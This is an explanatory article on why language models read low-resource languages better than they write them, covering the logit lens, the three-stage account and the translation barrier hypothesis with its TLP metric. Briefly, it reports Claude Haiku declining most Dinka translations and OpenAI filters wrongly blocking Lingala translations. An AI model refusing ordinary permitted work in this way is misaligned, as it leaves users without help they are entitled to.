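# Understanding and producing low-resource languages: do language models fail in their late layers?

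## How a language model gets from an input to a word in a particular language

A large language model takes a passage of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers set its internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on a very large collection of text, most of it in English and a few other widely written languages. A language with little text in that collection is a low-resource language for that model. Models often handle input in such a language better than they write it, and researchers have looked inside the models for the reason. One explanation is that the model arrives at the right meaning but fails, near the very end of the computation, to turn it into a word of the required language.

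*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes translation from Spanish to Marathi, a major language of western India that neither of the study's two main models officially supports. The prompt asks in English for a one-word translation and gives a Spanish word, such as *gata* (a female cat). In the kind of failure the paper examines, the model favours "cat" and "gato" partway through the computation, so the meaning is present, but it then outputs a wrong Marathi word.

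### Tokens, layers and the output matrix

Before the model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2, a family of Meta models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Many common English words are single tokens, but a word from a language that is rare in the training text usually breaks into several.

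The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2. This list is the state at that token's position. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 (seven billion parameters) and 80 in the largest (70 billion). Each layer combines information from the states at its own position and all earlier ones, computes a correction, and adds it:

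new state = old state + correction

The state therefore has the same length after every layer.

To predict the next token, the model takes the state at the last position after the last layer and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is high when the state points in much the same direction as the token's row. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "cat", "gato" and "dog", with scores of 5, 4 and 1, the probabilities would be about 72, 27 and 1 percent. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a Marathi word of four tokens takes four rounds.

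The model scores English, Spanish and Marathi tokens against each other in one list, and the same multiplication determines both the language and the word. This process has no separate step for choosing the language.

### Reading a middle layer

Because the state has the same length everywhere, nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output matrix too early. That is the whole of the method known as the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a score before the softmax). Bafna and colleagues write it as

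p_i = softmax(W_u · norm(h_i))

Here h_i is the state after layer i. The function norm rescales that state to a standard size, as the model does before its final prediction. W_u is the output matrix, and p_i contains a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The formula gives the model's real prediction at the last layer, and the prediction it would make without the remaining layers at any earlier one.

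In an example from Wendler and colleagues, the prompt shows four French words with their Chinese translations and then *fleur* ("flower") without one. After the last layer, the Chinese character for "flower" correctly ranks first. Some layers earlier, the lens gives the English word "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

They considered the tuned lens, which adds a small trained mapping to bring each middle state closer to the final prediction, but rejected it because the training would tend to erase the English words they were looking for. The plain lens has no such training, though the model does not necessarily later use a word that the lens finds in a middle layer.

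### Three stages, as a hypothesis

The pattern in the "flower" example also appeared in the average over many prompts. When Llama-2 translated into Chinese, neither the right Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it late, with a spike in the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues place the boundaries between these three phases at layers 40 and 70 in the 80-layer model.

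From this they proposed that the model works in three stages. The early layers assemble tokens into words and larger units of meaning. The middle layers work in what they call a concept space, where a state represents a meaning and lies near the words for it in several languages, closest to the English word. The late layers turn the concept into a word in the target language, the language the model is meant to answer in. On this reading, the English words in the middle layers are a side effect of training text that was almost 90 percent English, rather than a sign that the model first writes an English answer and then translates it.

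Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, proposed a similar sequence in which English has a larger role: the model understands the question, solves the task in English, then generates the answer in the language of the question. They tested this hypothesis by switching off parts of two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. First they identified the neurons (single rows or columns of the parameter matrices) that mattered consistently for text in one language. Switching off about 0.13 percent of all neurons, chosen this way, cut Vicuna's average summarisation score in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. In a test more relevant to the stages, they switched off only the language-specific neurons in the early layers. Reading comprehension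 held steady in English but fell by 14 percent in the other languages, all of which have plenty of text.

Later work mostly agrees on this outline but disagrees about the middle phase. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a different method, tracing which internal features contribute to an answer, and found the same three phases in a one-billion-parameter Llama. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared the internal states of Llama-3-8B on a thousand sentences in each of five languages. The states formed separate clusters at the start, converged towards the middle and separated again at the end, but those for Japanese and Korean never fully joined the rest. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) divides the last phase into a move towards the target language and then the choice of a token in the final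 layer.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) concludes that the concept space is largely centred on English rather than universal. This matters little for conversion, the step from concept to target-language word, because the model still has to find the Marathi word whether it starts from an English-centred concept or a neutral one.

Model size may matter more. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models answering multiple-choice questions. In the smaller models, English answers were more probable than native-language ones in the middle layers, which fits the three-stage account. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the answer in the question's language was already more probable from layer 22 onward. If larger models do more of their processing in the question's language,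 the account of a late move out of a shared space describes them less well. The logit lens also requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot use it on closed commercial models. In January 2026, *When Meanings Meet* still described the three stages as something that research on models' internals "has proposed", and that degree of caution seems right.

### An early low-resource case: Estonian

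Wendler and colleagues begin with a remark from a 2023 Estonian news story that the machine thinks in English and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. Their main experiments use Chinese, German, French and Russian. Chinese makes up only 0.13 percent of Llama-2's training text, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis on the smallest Llama-2 for Estonian, which they class as low-resource.

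Only one of the researchers' 99 Estonian words was a single token, compared with 13 percent of the Russian words and 43 percent of the German ones. They had chosen the Chinese words so that every one was a single token. For words of several tokens, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, even a single letter. This measure is generous because a correct first token does not guarantee a correct word.

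The three tasks came out differently:

- When the model only had to repeat an Estonian word, Estonian overtook English already in the middle layers.
- When it had to translate a word into Estonian, the probabilities in the middle layers gathered on the correct English word and moved to Estonian only in the final layers. The final success rate was well below that of the other languages.
- When it had to fill a gap in an Estonian sentence, success after the last layer was zero. In the middle layers, where the lens gave English words, it was only slightly above zero.

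The translation result is what one would expect if conversion were the weak point, because the right English word appears in the middle layers and too little Estonian appears at the end. But a conversion failure is defined for a single item, as a wrong final answer when the right concept could be read from an earlier layer. The published curves are averages over all the words, so they do not show whether the words that failed at the end were the same ones whose English equivalents had appeared earlier.

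In the gap-filling task, by contrast, the right word hardly appeared in any language at any depth, so the failure probably didn't start in the late layers. Wendler and colleagues think the task was too hard for a model with so little Estonian. They add that the score might have been higher if they had accepted synonyms or had human experts, rather than GPT-4, write the sentences. A test of one small model on 99 words can't settle much, but the model appeared to fail in two quite different ways in Estonian.

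### The claim and its rivals

Bafna and colleagues hypothesize that a large share of poor output in languages that are not well-resourced comes from failures in the model's internal transfer of an answer into the target language. They call this step translation, but "conversion" is less confusing because the user may not have asked for a translation. In their test on 108 language pairs, they attribute most of the error to this step for a majority of pairs.

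If the model fails mostly when converting its answer into the target language, developers could concentrate on the final layers and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If it more often fails to work out the answer, Bafna and colleagues think a separate translation system is more promising.

There are at least three other ways to end up with a wrong word.

**The model did not understand the input.** If the request had given the word for "cat" in Telugu instead of Spanish, the model might never have reached the concept, and a perfect command of Marathi would not have helped. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) compares models that write out their reasoning before they answer across ten languages, and attributes their weaker results outside English mainly to failures to understand the input.

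**The model did not recall the answer.** A model asked in Japanese for Thailand's main religion may understand every word and still fail to retrieve "Buddhism", which it would have retrieved in English. This hardly arises with "cat", where the input already carries the meaning. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the correct English answer was missing from the middle layers in most of the errors they examined on Japanese prompts. They did not test any low-resource languages.

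**The model may form the concept in a state that the late layers cannot convert into the right word.** These layers might be able to produce the Marathi word from a typical "cat" state but receive an atypical one. The fault would then lie in earlier layers, even though it became visible only in the output. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports a finding that fits this explanation. In every model tested, the less training data a language had, the more its final-layer states pointed in similar directions, which could make them harder for the output matrix to separate. This is a correlation, though, and poor conversion in the late layers could just as well cause the similarity.

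The logit lens can only partly distinguish between these explanations. If the right word never appears in the middle layers, the model may have failed to understand the input or to recall the answer. It may also have represented the concept in an unusual form that the lens misses, because the lens decodes states with the model's output matrix, which can't decode that form. If the right word appears in the middle layers and then disappears, failures of understanding and recall become unlikely. The concept may still be in a form that the late layers can't use, since the lens may detect a trace of "cat" even in such a state.

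### Wrong language or wrong word

The final output can also be in the wrong language, fail to express the intended concept, or both. A model asked for the Marathi word for "cat" may print the English word instead, an error researchers call language confusion. Or it may print the Marathi word for "dog", or a meaningless string that looks like Marathi.

Bafna and colleagues label each output as on-target or off-target for its language and correct or incorrect for its meaning. They count an output as a final success only if it is both on-target and correct, so when the answer should be the Marathi word for "cat", the English "cat" and the Marathi word for "dog" each count as one failure. Either can be a conversion failure if "cat" was readable earlier, but they suggest different faults. A model that prints "cat" has kept the concept but not switched to Marathi, while a model that prints the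 Marathi word for "dog" has switched languages but either lost the concept on the way or never had a firm link between the concept and its Marathi word.

These errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A user who reads no Marathi can still see that "cat" is English. Catching a wrong Marathi word requires a speaker of the language or a list of accepted translations, and a program that checks only the language of the output will count the wrong word as correct.

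## How much better models read low-resource languages than they write them

Translation tests can compare how well a model understands a language with how well it writes it, without examining the model's internals. Translating from Amharic into English requires a model to understand Amharic and write English, while translating the other way requires it to understand English and write Amharic. Models both understand and write English well, so if they translate much better into English than into Amharic, that suggests they read Amharic better than they write it.

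### Scores in the two directions

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Bansal, Lewis and colleagues made this comparison with 2,100 sentences about COVID-19 and related topics, which people had translated into dozens of languages. They gave every model the same instruction and scored its output from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many letter sequences and words the output shares with a human translation.

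| Language | GPT-5.4, into English | GPT-5.4, from English | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, into English | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from English | Claude Haiku 4.5, into English | Claude Haiku 4.5, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75 | 75 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 73 |
| Swahili | 68 | 61 | 68 | 60 | 62 | 56 |
| Bengali | 71 | 46 | 70 | 44 | 68 | 48 |
| Nepali | 73 | 49 | 72 | 49 | 70 | 50 |
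| Amharic | 61 | 31 | 61 | 33 | 56 | 28 |

The Spanish scores are nearly equal, while the Amharic scores differ by about 30 points for each of the three models. Amharic and Nepali belong to a group that Bansal and colleagues describe as mostly low-resource.

Sometimes the models did not produce the requested language at all. When asked to write in Kurmanji, GPT-5.4 and Gemini always answered in Sorani, a different kind of Kurdish with a different script. Gemini returned nothing for 55 percent of the sentences it was asked to translate into Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

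GPT-5.4 scored 46 when writing Lingala, a Central African language, and 51 when reading it, if the reading score excludes sentences whose English translations were wrongly blocked by OpenAI's content filters. The researchers had counted those translations, 27 percent of the total, as blank, which lowered the reading score to 39 and made Lingala look like an exception to the pattern.

Romansh, which 40,000 to 60,000 people speak in Switzerland, shows the same asymmetry with German in place of English. It has five regional written forms and a constructed common standard, Rumantsch Grischun. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues tested several models on all six in *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025), using chrF, a version of the same measure based only on letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 69 and 78 when translating into German, and 44 to 66 when translating into Romansh. The gap was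 widest for Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, at 69 for reading and 44 for writing. GPT-4o scored 64 and 41 on Sutsilvan.

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

The two scores are for texts in different languages, so we can't conclude from them that these models understand Sutsilvan about one and a half times as well as they write it.

The measure chrF cuts the model's translation and the human one into sequences of one to six characters. P is the share of the model's sequences that also occur in the human translation, and R is the share of the human translation's sequences that the model reproduced. The score is

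chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives R more weight than P. The "++" version adds single words and pairs of words. How many sequences match by luck, and how many a small mistake destroys, depends on the script and on the length of words. Chinese packs more information into each character than English does, so one different character costs more. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) includes chrF scores for Google's Gemma 3 that show how far this can go. The base model scored 62 into English, 50 into Italian, 24.5 into Amharic and 21.5 into Chinese. Taken at face value, Gemma writes Amharic better than Chinese, which is hard to believe of a model that will have seen far more Chinese.

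Languages that build long words out of many parts face a further penalty in scoring. In Marathi, *gharat* means "in the house" and *gharatun* means "from the house". A model that writes the first for the second gets its only word wrong, while a model that makes the same mistake in English still gets "the house" right. BLEU, an older measure that matches whole words, therefore takes much more off the score for the Marathi mistake. The letter-based measures reduce this effect but do not remove it. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) uses chrF++ as its main measure because it follows human judgement more closely than BLEU does, especially in languages with rich word formation. In that paper, too, most systems scored higher when translating out of Esperanto than into it.

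Memorized English text can also inflate the difference. Many of the COVID-19 sentences come from Wikipedia and PubMed, so a model may have trained on the English originals and partly memorized them. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the test and training data overlap for some high-scoring languages but could not confirm it.

Comparing a translation score with a comprehension test creates a different problem. Many comprehension tests are multiple-choice, and guessing sets a floor under the result. With four options, a model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest can expect to score

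k + (1 − k)/4

If the share of questions a model can answer without guessing falls from 80 to 20 percent, its score on a four-option test falls only from 85 to 40 percent, so the test understates the loss. Guessing doesn't help in the same way when the model has to write a correct sentence in Marathi. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes translation into African languages as notably harder than tasks such as classifying topics or answering questions about a passage. That is probably true, but the size of the difference means little, because those tasks are scored by the percentage of correct choices and translation by how much its letters overlap with those of a reference translation. The report also points out that translation requires comprehension as well as generation.

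### Comparisons that hold one side fixed

A sounder way to judge generation is to compare different systems on the same target language and human translations. If another system scores much higher, the measure cannot be the reason for the first system's low score.

In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini models with a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model that they had trained further on Romansh text. On translation from German into Sutsilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small model reached a BLEU score of about 41, against 17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 15 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. From Sutsilvan into German, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher than the small model, with 93 against 91 on COMET, a trained measure of whether a translation preserves the meaning. Gemini 3.7 Flash was thus at least as good as the small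 model at reading Sutsilvan and far worse at writing it. This is some of the clearest evidence for the asymmetry in a truly low-resource language.

Much of Gemini's difficulty, however, was in producing the right variety of Romansh. When Vamvas and colleagues asked the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate into Sutsilvan in their 2025 tests, its output scored 57 against the human translation into Rumantsch Grischun and only 44 against the Sutsilvan one. The output roughly kept the meaning but was in a variety with more text online. This error is closer to language confusion than to a missing word, and it would be less likely in a language with a single written standard.

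Human ratings also avoid this problem, because a rater can apply one scale to every language. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) compared their own translation models with the strongest existing systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The existing systems averaged 1.61 across 18 pairs from a better-resourced language into a low-resource one, and 2.69 across 15 pairs in the other direction. However, the two groups don't contain the same languages. The existing systems also averaged 2.66 across eight pairs between two low-resource languages, where the writing should be no easier than in the first group. The particular languages or systems in the first group must therefore account for some of its low score.

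Researchers can measure comprehension alone by keeping the output in English and varying only the language of the input. The same metric then applies to every answer, and a model's poor writing in the low-resource language cannot lower its score.

### Comprehension falls too

The translation results of Alastruey and colleagues already contain such a comparison. Their test set exists in 275 languages, which they group by how much translated text is available for training. For translation into English, the human translations are always in English, so scores for different source languages are comparable. These are the average chrF++ scores of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

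| Resource level of the other language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65 | 63 |
| Mid | 51 | 41 |
| Low | 35 | 24 |
| Very low | 27 | 15 |
| Zero | 25 | 12 |

The first column is more informative. Gemma's score there falls 40 points between the high-resource languages and those with no training data, although it writes English throughout. Gemma is worse at writing these languages than at reading them, but it can hardly read the ones at the bottom of the table either. The last few points of its score may mean nothing, since even an unrelated English sentence shares some letters with the correct one.

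Individual failures are roughly what these averages would suggest. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda, how to apply for a passport. It misread the word for "paper" as "kilometres" and replied with a question about the distance to a place called Lobo. Bansal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to translate Dinka sentences into English. It declined to translate 62 percent of them, often replying that it did not know the language well enough.

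The most careful test of comprehension alone comes from da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*. Five models from five laboratories read an article and answered questions about it. The questions, the correct answers and the models' replies were in English throughout, and only the language of the article changed. The 150 articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in an unusually large number of languages. Besides English and Portuguese, the study covers 16 languages. The researchers sorted most of them on an existing scale of digital resources that runs from 0 (almost none) to 5:

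- **Class 0:** Fon
- **Class 1:** Nepali, Samoan, Guarani, Malagasy and Aymara
- **Class 2:** Icelandic, Maltese, Haitian Creole, Swahili, Xhosa and Amharic
- **Class 3:** Georgian and Cebuano
- **Class 4:** Basque
- **No clear class:** Ayacucho Quechua

Each reply received a score from 0 to 1 based on the words it shared with the correct answer. The comprehension gap is the score with the English article minus the score with the translated one. On the more demanding questions, the models averaged 0.456 with English articles, and the mean gap for the 16 languages was 0.077, or about 17 percent of the English score. All five models had a gap, and it tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources, with a rank correlation of −0.594 between resource class and gap. Swahili was an exception, with a smaller gap than Portuguese.

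The 17 percent loss is much smaller than the drop in Gemma's translation scores, and most of it isn't specific to low-resource languages. Portuguese, which has abundant training text, had a gap of 0.061, and the average gap for the 16 languages was only 0.016 larger. Part of the loss they share with Portuguese may come from the scoring. The correct answers derive from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can reuse the expected words, while a model that reads Portuguese may give the same answer in different words and lose points. The extra 0.016 is probably a better estimate of the effect of scarce training data than the full gap, though it is an average over languages as different as Basque and Fon.

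Two other results suggest that the gap is more than an artefact. Human raters compared two replies by the same model to the same question, and when they had a preference, they chose the reply based on the higher-resource language 62 percent of the time. The gap was also about twice as large, at 0.152, on questions that the articles' editors had written. However, all 16 languages have a sizeable body of carefully translated articles online. Many of the languages in Gemma's bottom rows probably don't, and the loss of comprehension is likely to be greater in those languages.

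Resources do not fully explain comprehension either. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short scenarios in 12 languages. One was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary," after which the model had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answers were yes or no, so the test required almost no writing.

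Each of the three models did better in at least one other language than in English. GPT-4o answered 94 percent correctly in Spanish, 92 percent in Catalan and 82 percent in English. Catalan has far less text than English, but it closely resembles Spanish, and all three models were more accurate in languages whose vocabulary is close to Spanish. Accuracy was by far the lowest in Japanese, at 59 percent for GPT-4o and 51 percent, about chance, for DeepSeek-V3. Japanese speakers got 98 percent right, so the translated scenarios don't explain the models' low scores.

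None of the 12 languages is low-resource in the way Fon or Dinka is, and newer models have replaced all three. Even so, the Japanese result is a reason not to assume that a model understood a question it answered wrongly in Japanese, even though its training data contains plenty of Japanese text.

### Grammar that a model knows but does not state

If models have learned more of a low-resource language than they can write, the probabilities they assign to sentences might be evidence of this. A model could assign a higher probability to the correct form of a sentence than to an incorrect one, even if it can't label that form correct when prompted.

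Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested this in 101 languages, using more than 121,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single ending. In one English pair, the correct sentence begins "Many details remain" and the incorrect one "Many details remains". They tested each model in two ways. In the first, they calculated how probable the model found each sentence and counted the pair as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. In the second, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was grammatical. Their measure of hidden knowledge is

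gap = accuracy from probabilities − accuracy when asked

They divided the languages into four tiers by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. The lowest tier contains 36 languages with at most ten million tokens each. The table gives the accuracy from probabilities, averaged over the largest model in each of six families, after training to follow instructions. Guessing would give 50 percent.

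| Tokens in Common Crawl | Examples | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | English, Russian, Spanish | 95% |
| 1 to 100 billion | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 90% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 79% |
| At most 10 million | Abkhaz, Gothic, Nheengatu | 63% |

In the best-resourced languages, the smallest Gemma 3 had a gap of 23 percentage points, so it had learned a good deal of grammar that its answers did not reflect. The largest Gemma 3 had a gap of only 4 points. In the lowest-resource tier, the gap was small for both models, at about 4 and 5 points respectively.

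That gap is small because the model has little knowledge of languages such as Abkhaz and Gothic to state. In the lowest tier, the largest Gemma 3 scored 62 percent from its probabilities, 12 points above guessing, so its stated answers could fall at most about 12 points short of that score unless they were worse than guesses. In the best-resourced tier, they could fall 45 points short. The model still states its knowledge less well in the lowest tier, where its answers lose about 40 percent of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 8 percent in the best-resourced tier. But even if its answers in the lowest tier matched its probabilities, their accuracy would rise only from 57 to 62 percent.

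This limits how much better expression could help. If a model has never learned which ending a verb takes, no change to its late layers will bring out the right one, however well it understands the sentence. Reading may also be easier than writing because a reader can often follow a sentence without knowing why its verb ends as it does, while a writer has to choose the ending.

The measurements may understate what models know. When Chen and Jumelet put a short introduction in the same language before the test sentences, accuracy rose, most of all in low-resource languages, so the models had some knowledge that didn't appear in the plain probabilities. The lowest tier also includes extinct languages such as Gothic and Hittite, which may pull its average below that of living languages with little text. The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, so it doesn't measure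 vocabulary, such as whether a model knows the Abkhaz word for "cat".

Models score nearly 30 points above chance in the tier that includes Gujarati, Welsh and Breton. They have enough grammatical knowledge of these languages that a failure to express it would matter, and the claim that models have competence their writing doesn't show is easier to defend for Welsh than for Abkhaz.

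## Word translation: correct in a middle layer, wrong at the output

Bafna and colleagues used single-word translation to look for where in the computation a Marathi word goes missing, which a gap between reading and writing scores does not reveal. Their "translation barrier hypothesis" is that the model often works out the concept but then fails to convert it into a word in the target language. Single-word translation suits this test because the researchers know the concept in advance and can recognise it in a middle layer, whatever language it appears in.

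### Word lists and models

The researchers asked ChatGPT for 200 each of English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They dropped proper nouns, culturally specific terms and anything missing from WordNet, a large database of English words, then drew 100 words from each class. For each of these 400 concepts, they collected words in 35 other languages from Google Translate, including synonyms and other senses, and more words in English. These words became the accepted answers for each concept in the 36 languages.

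All 36 languages are target languages. Spanish, Hindi and Telugu (a language of southern India) are also source languages, which makes 108 pairs. Bafna and colleagues call languages high-, mid- or low-resource without a numerical cutoff, and they record which ones each model officially supports. Neither model officially supports Telugu, Amharic, Bosnian, Catalan, Cebuano, Marathi, Nepali, Swahili, Tamil, Uzbek or Yoruba. These languages are not equally low-resource, since Catalan has far more text than Yoruba.

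Cohere's Aya-23-8B supports 23 languages, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports eight. Both have eight billion parameters and date from 2024, which makes them small and old by the standards of late 2026. The prompt contained no worked examples, and the models always output the most probable token.

### Reading a word of several tokens

The logit lens decodes one token at a time, but a Marathi word may take four, so Bafna and colleagues run the model in rounds. In each round, they record the most probable token at every layer they track, add only the last layer's token to the text, and run the model again. The word they assign to layer 28, for instance, is the sequence of tokens they recorded at that layer across all the rounds.

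Suppose "cat" ranks first at layer 28, but the last layer produces the first piece of a Marathi word. In the second round, the text already contains that piece, so the reading at layer 28 may be the next Marathi piece, "cat" again or something unrelated. This can produce odd mixtures. In one Hindi-to-Turkish example, the fifth-last layer gives the Korean word for "animal" with the Turkish plural ending *-lar*. The researchers list it as the right concept in Korean, although it would fail a strict comparison with a Korean dictionary.

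This procedure probably favours languages whose words are single tokens. "Cat" is complete after one round, but a six-token Tamil word can form in a middle layer only if the last layer's tokens allow it. The procedure therefore probably misses some correct concepts.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, handle long words differently. They choose a candidate word in advance, feed the model its tokens one by one, and average the log probabilities a layer assigns to them. This treats long and short words more equally but can only score words on a prepared list.

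### What counts as correct

A middle-layer reading counts as correct if it matches an accepted word in any of the languages except the source, but the output must match an accepted word in the target language.

The researchers also identified the language of each reading. If the reading matched an accepted word, they took the language from that word's list. Otherwise they used a language-identification program from Meta's No Language Left Behind translation project and discarded any label outside their 36 languages. They checked a sample from two language pairs by hand and found 80 percent of the labels correct, using a lenient standard under which a label only had to fit one of the words in a mixed reading. Labeling errors make it less clear when the model changes language, but they do not affect the count of right and wrong words.

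### Translation loss and its share of failures

Translation loss (TL) compares the best middle-layer reading of a word with the output. For a source word x, and a model with L layers, it is

TL(x) = max M′(reading at layer i) − M(output at layer L), over all layers i < L

M is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. M′ scores a middle-layer reading the same way, but by a looser standard. The maximum of M′ is 1 if at least one layer before the last gives a correct reading. The researchers tracked the last ten layers, so the maximum covers nine. Including earlier layers gave similar results.

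The loss is 1 for a conversion failure, where the concept was readable in an earlier layer but the output is wrong. It is 0 if the reading and the output are both right or both wrong. It is −1 if the output is right although no earlier layer gave a correct reading, but this is uncommon. In both models, more than 91 percent of correct outputs followed a correct reading in a language other than the target.

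The translation loss proportion (TLP) adds up the losses and divides by the number of failures:

TLP = sum of TL(x) over all words / number of words with a wrong output

In an invented test of 400 words, some middle layer gives a correct reading for 300. The model outputs the right word in the target language for 100 of those 300, and the other 200 are conversion failures. The remaining 100 words have no correct reading at any layer and also come out wrong, so there are 300 failures. TLP is 200/300, or 67 percent. The other 33 percent of failures count as failures to work out the concept.

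The same result follows from intermediate accuracy (I) and final accuracy (F):

TLP = (I − F) / (1 − F)

Here I is 75 percent and F is 25 percent, which gives 50/75, again 67 percent.

### How much failure conversion accounts for

TLP exceeded 50 percent for 65 percent of the language pairs with Aya and 78 percent with Llama. These are its averages over all 36 target languages:

| Source language | TLP, Aya | TLP, Llama |
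|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Average of the three | 49.6% | 59.4% |

When Llama translated words from Hindi, a middle layer gave a correct reading for 75 percent of them on average, but the final output was correct for only 34 percent. Output accuracy also varied much more across target languages, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, compared with 8 for middle-layer accuracy. The hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern if the first step is much the same for every target language and the second is not.

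The highest TLP was 91.1 percent for Llama, from Spanish to Marathi, and 82.3 percent for Aya, from Spanish to Catalan. Without the pairs that have Telugu as the source or English as the target, TLP exceeded 50 percent in every pair for Aya and in 90 percent of pairs for Llama.

These figures come from the June 2025 version. The abstract of the version published that December still covers 108 pairs but gives no percentages. Conversion accounts for "a significant portion" of failures in the June abstract and "a dominant portion" of the error for most pairs in the December one. The stronger wording fits the June figures for single pairs, but not Aya's overall average, which is just under half.

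### The change of language near the end

The readings are also evidence about whether the model works in two steps. Among correct readings, the share in the target language stayed low through the middle layers and rose sharply in about the last four. Wendler and colleagues had seen Chinese words overtake English ones at a similar depth. The largest jump came at or after the fourth-to-last layer in Aya and the third-to-last in Llama. The timing of this jump did not correlate with final accuracy, so a late change of language does not by itself seem to harm the answer.

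With French as the target, correct French words replaced correct words in other languages. The same happened with Indonesian in Llama, which does not officially support it, so the amount of training text probably matters more than official support. With Marathi, the correct words in other languages disappeared, but few correct Marathi words replaced them. English was an exception, because correct English words appeared early and remained to the end. A model translating into English may have little or nothing left to convert.

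English was the most common language of correct readings before the change, but it made up only 30.7 percent of them in Aya and 48.5 percent in Llama. Most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages. When the models translated Spanish words into Uzbek, for example, the Persian word for "floor" appeared at one layer and the Vietnamese word for "slow" at another. The mix looked similar across target languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Aya in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*. They found that related languages were active during translation, whereas more English-centred models relied on a single intermediate language.

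The exact shares are less reliable than the general finding because they depend on the word lists. The German list has almost ten accepted words per concept and each Chinese list has one, so a German reading has many more chances to match. The bias towards single tokens favours English. Still, a test that accepted only English in the middle layers would have missed about half of Llama's correct readings and more than two-thirds of Aya's.

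### When the source language is the difficulty

The clearest evidence against a purely late failure comes from Telugu. With Telugu source words, Aya's intermediate accuracy averaged 25 percent, compared with 85 percent for Spanish. Aya did badly even when the target was French, which it writes well. Bafna and colleagues conclude that Aya does not understand the Telugu words.

Llama reached 69 percent on the same words, so the word list cannot be the main problem. The list is imperfect, though. Its Telugu entry for "cliff" is the English word written in Telugu script, which one of the models turned into "clic" when translating it into Italian.

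A low TLP does not mean that conversion works, as translation from Telugu to Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, shows. Aya had no correct reading for 74 percent of the words, and it failed to convert nearly all of the remaining 26 percent. TLP for this pair is therefore at most about 26 percent, even though conversion almost always failed when Aya had a correct reading. A word that the model does not understand counts only as a failure of understanding, even if the model could not have produced the Cebuano word anyway. If Aya understood every Telugu word, most of its Cebuano answers would probably still be wrong, and TLP would rise sharply.

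The share of readable concepts that end up as correct words is a more direct measure of how well the late layers work than TLP is. That share is 100 out of 300 in the invented example and close to zero for Telugu to Cebuano. TLP measures how the failures in a particular test divide between the two steps, which depends heavily on how easy the input is to understand.

Most of the strong results come from common Spanish and Hindi words, which these models understand well. Someone who uses a chatbot in Telugu writes the question in Telugu and wants the answer in Telugu too, so Aya's 17.5 percent with Telugu source words may be more relevant to them than its 71.6 percent with Spanish ones.

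### Intermediate accuracy and the target language

Aya's intermediate accuracy on the same Spanish words was 32.9 percentage points higher when the target language was English than when it was Amharic. If the first step were independent of the target language, the model should understand the words equally well in both cases. Accuracy could also differ noticeably between target languages that Aya supports. For Hindi words, it was 12 points higher with English as the target than with Japanese.

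Bafna and colleagues take this as a sign that working out the concept and choosing the language are not fully separate. They infer that even with perfect conversion, models would translate less accurately into low-resource languages, because the concept is less often available for those targets.

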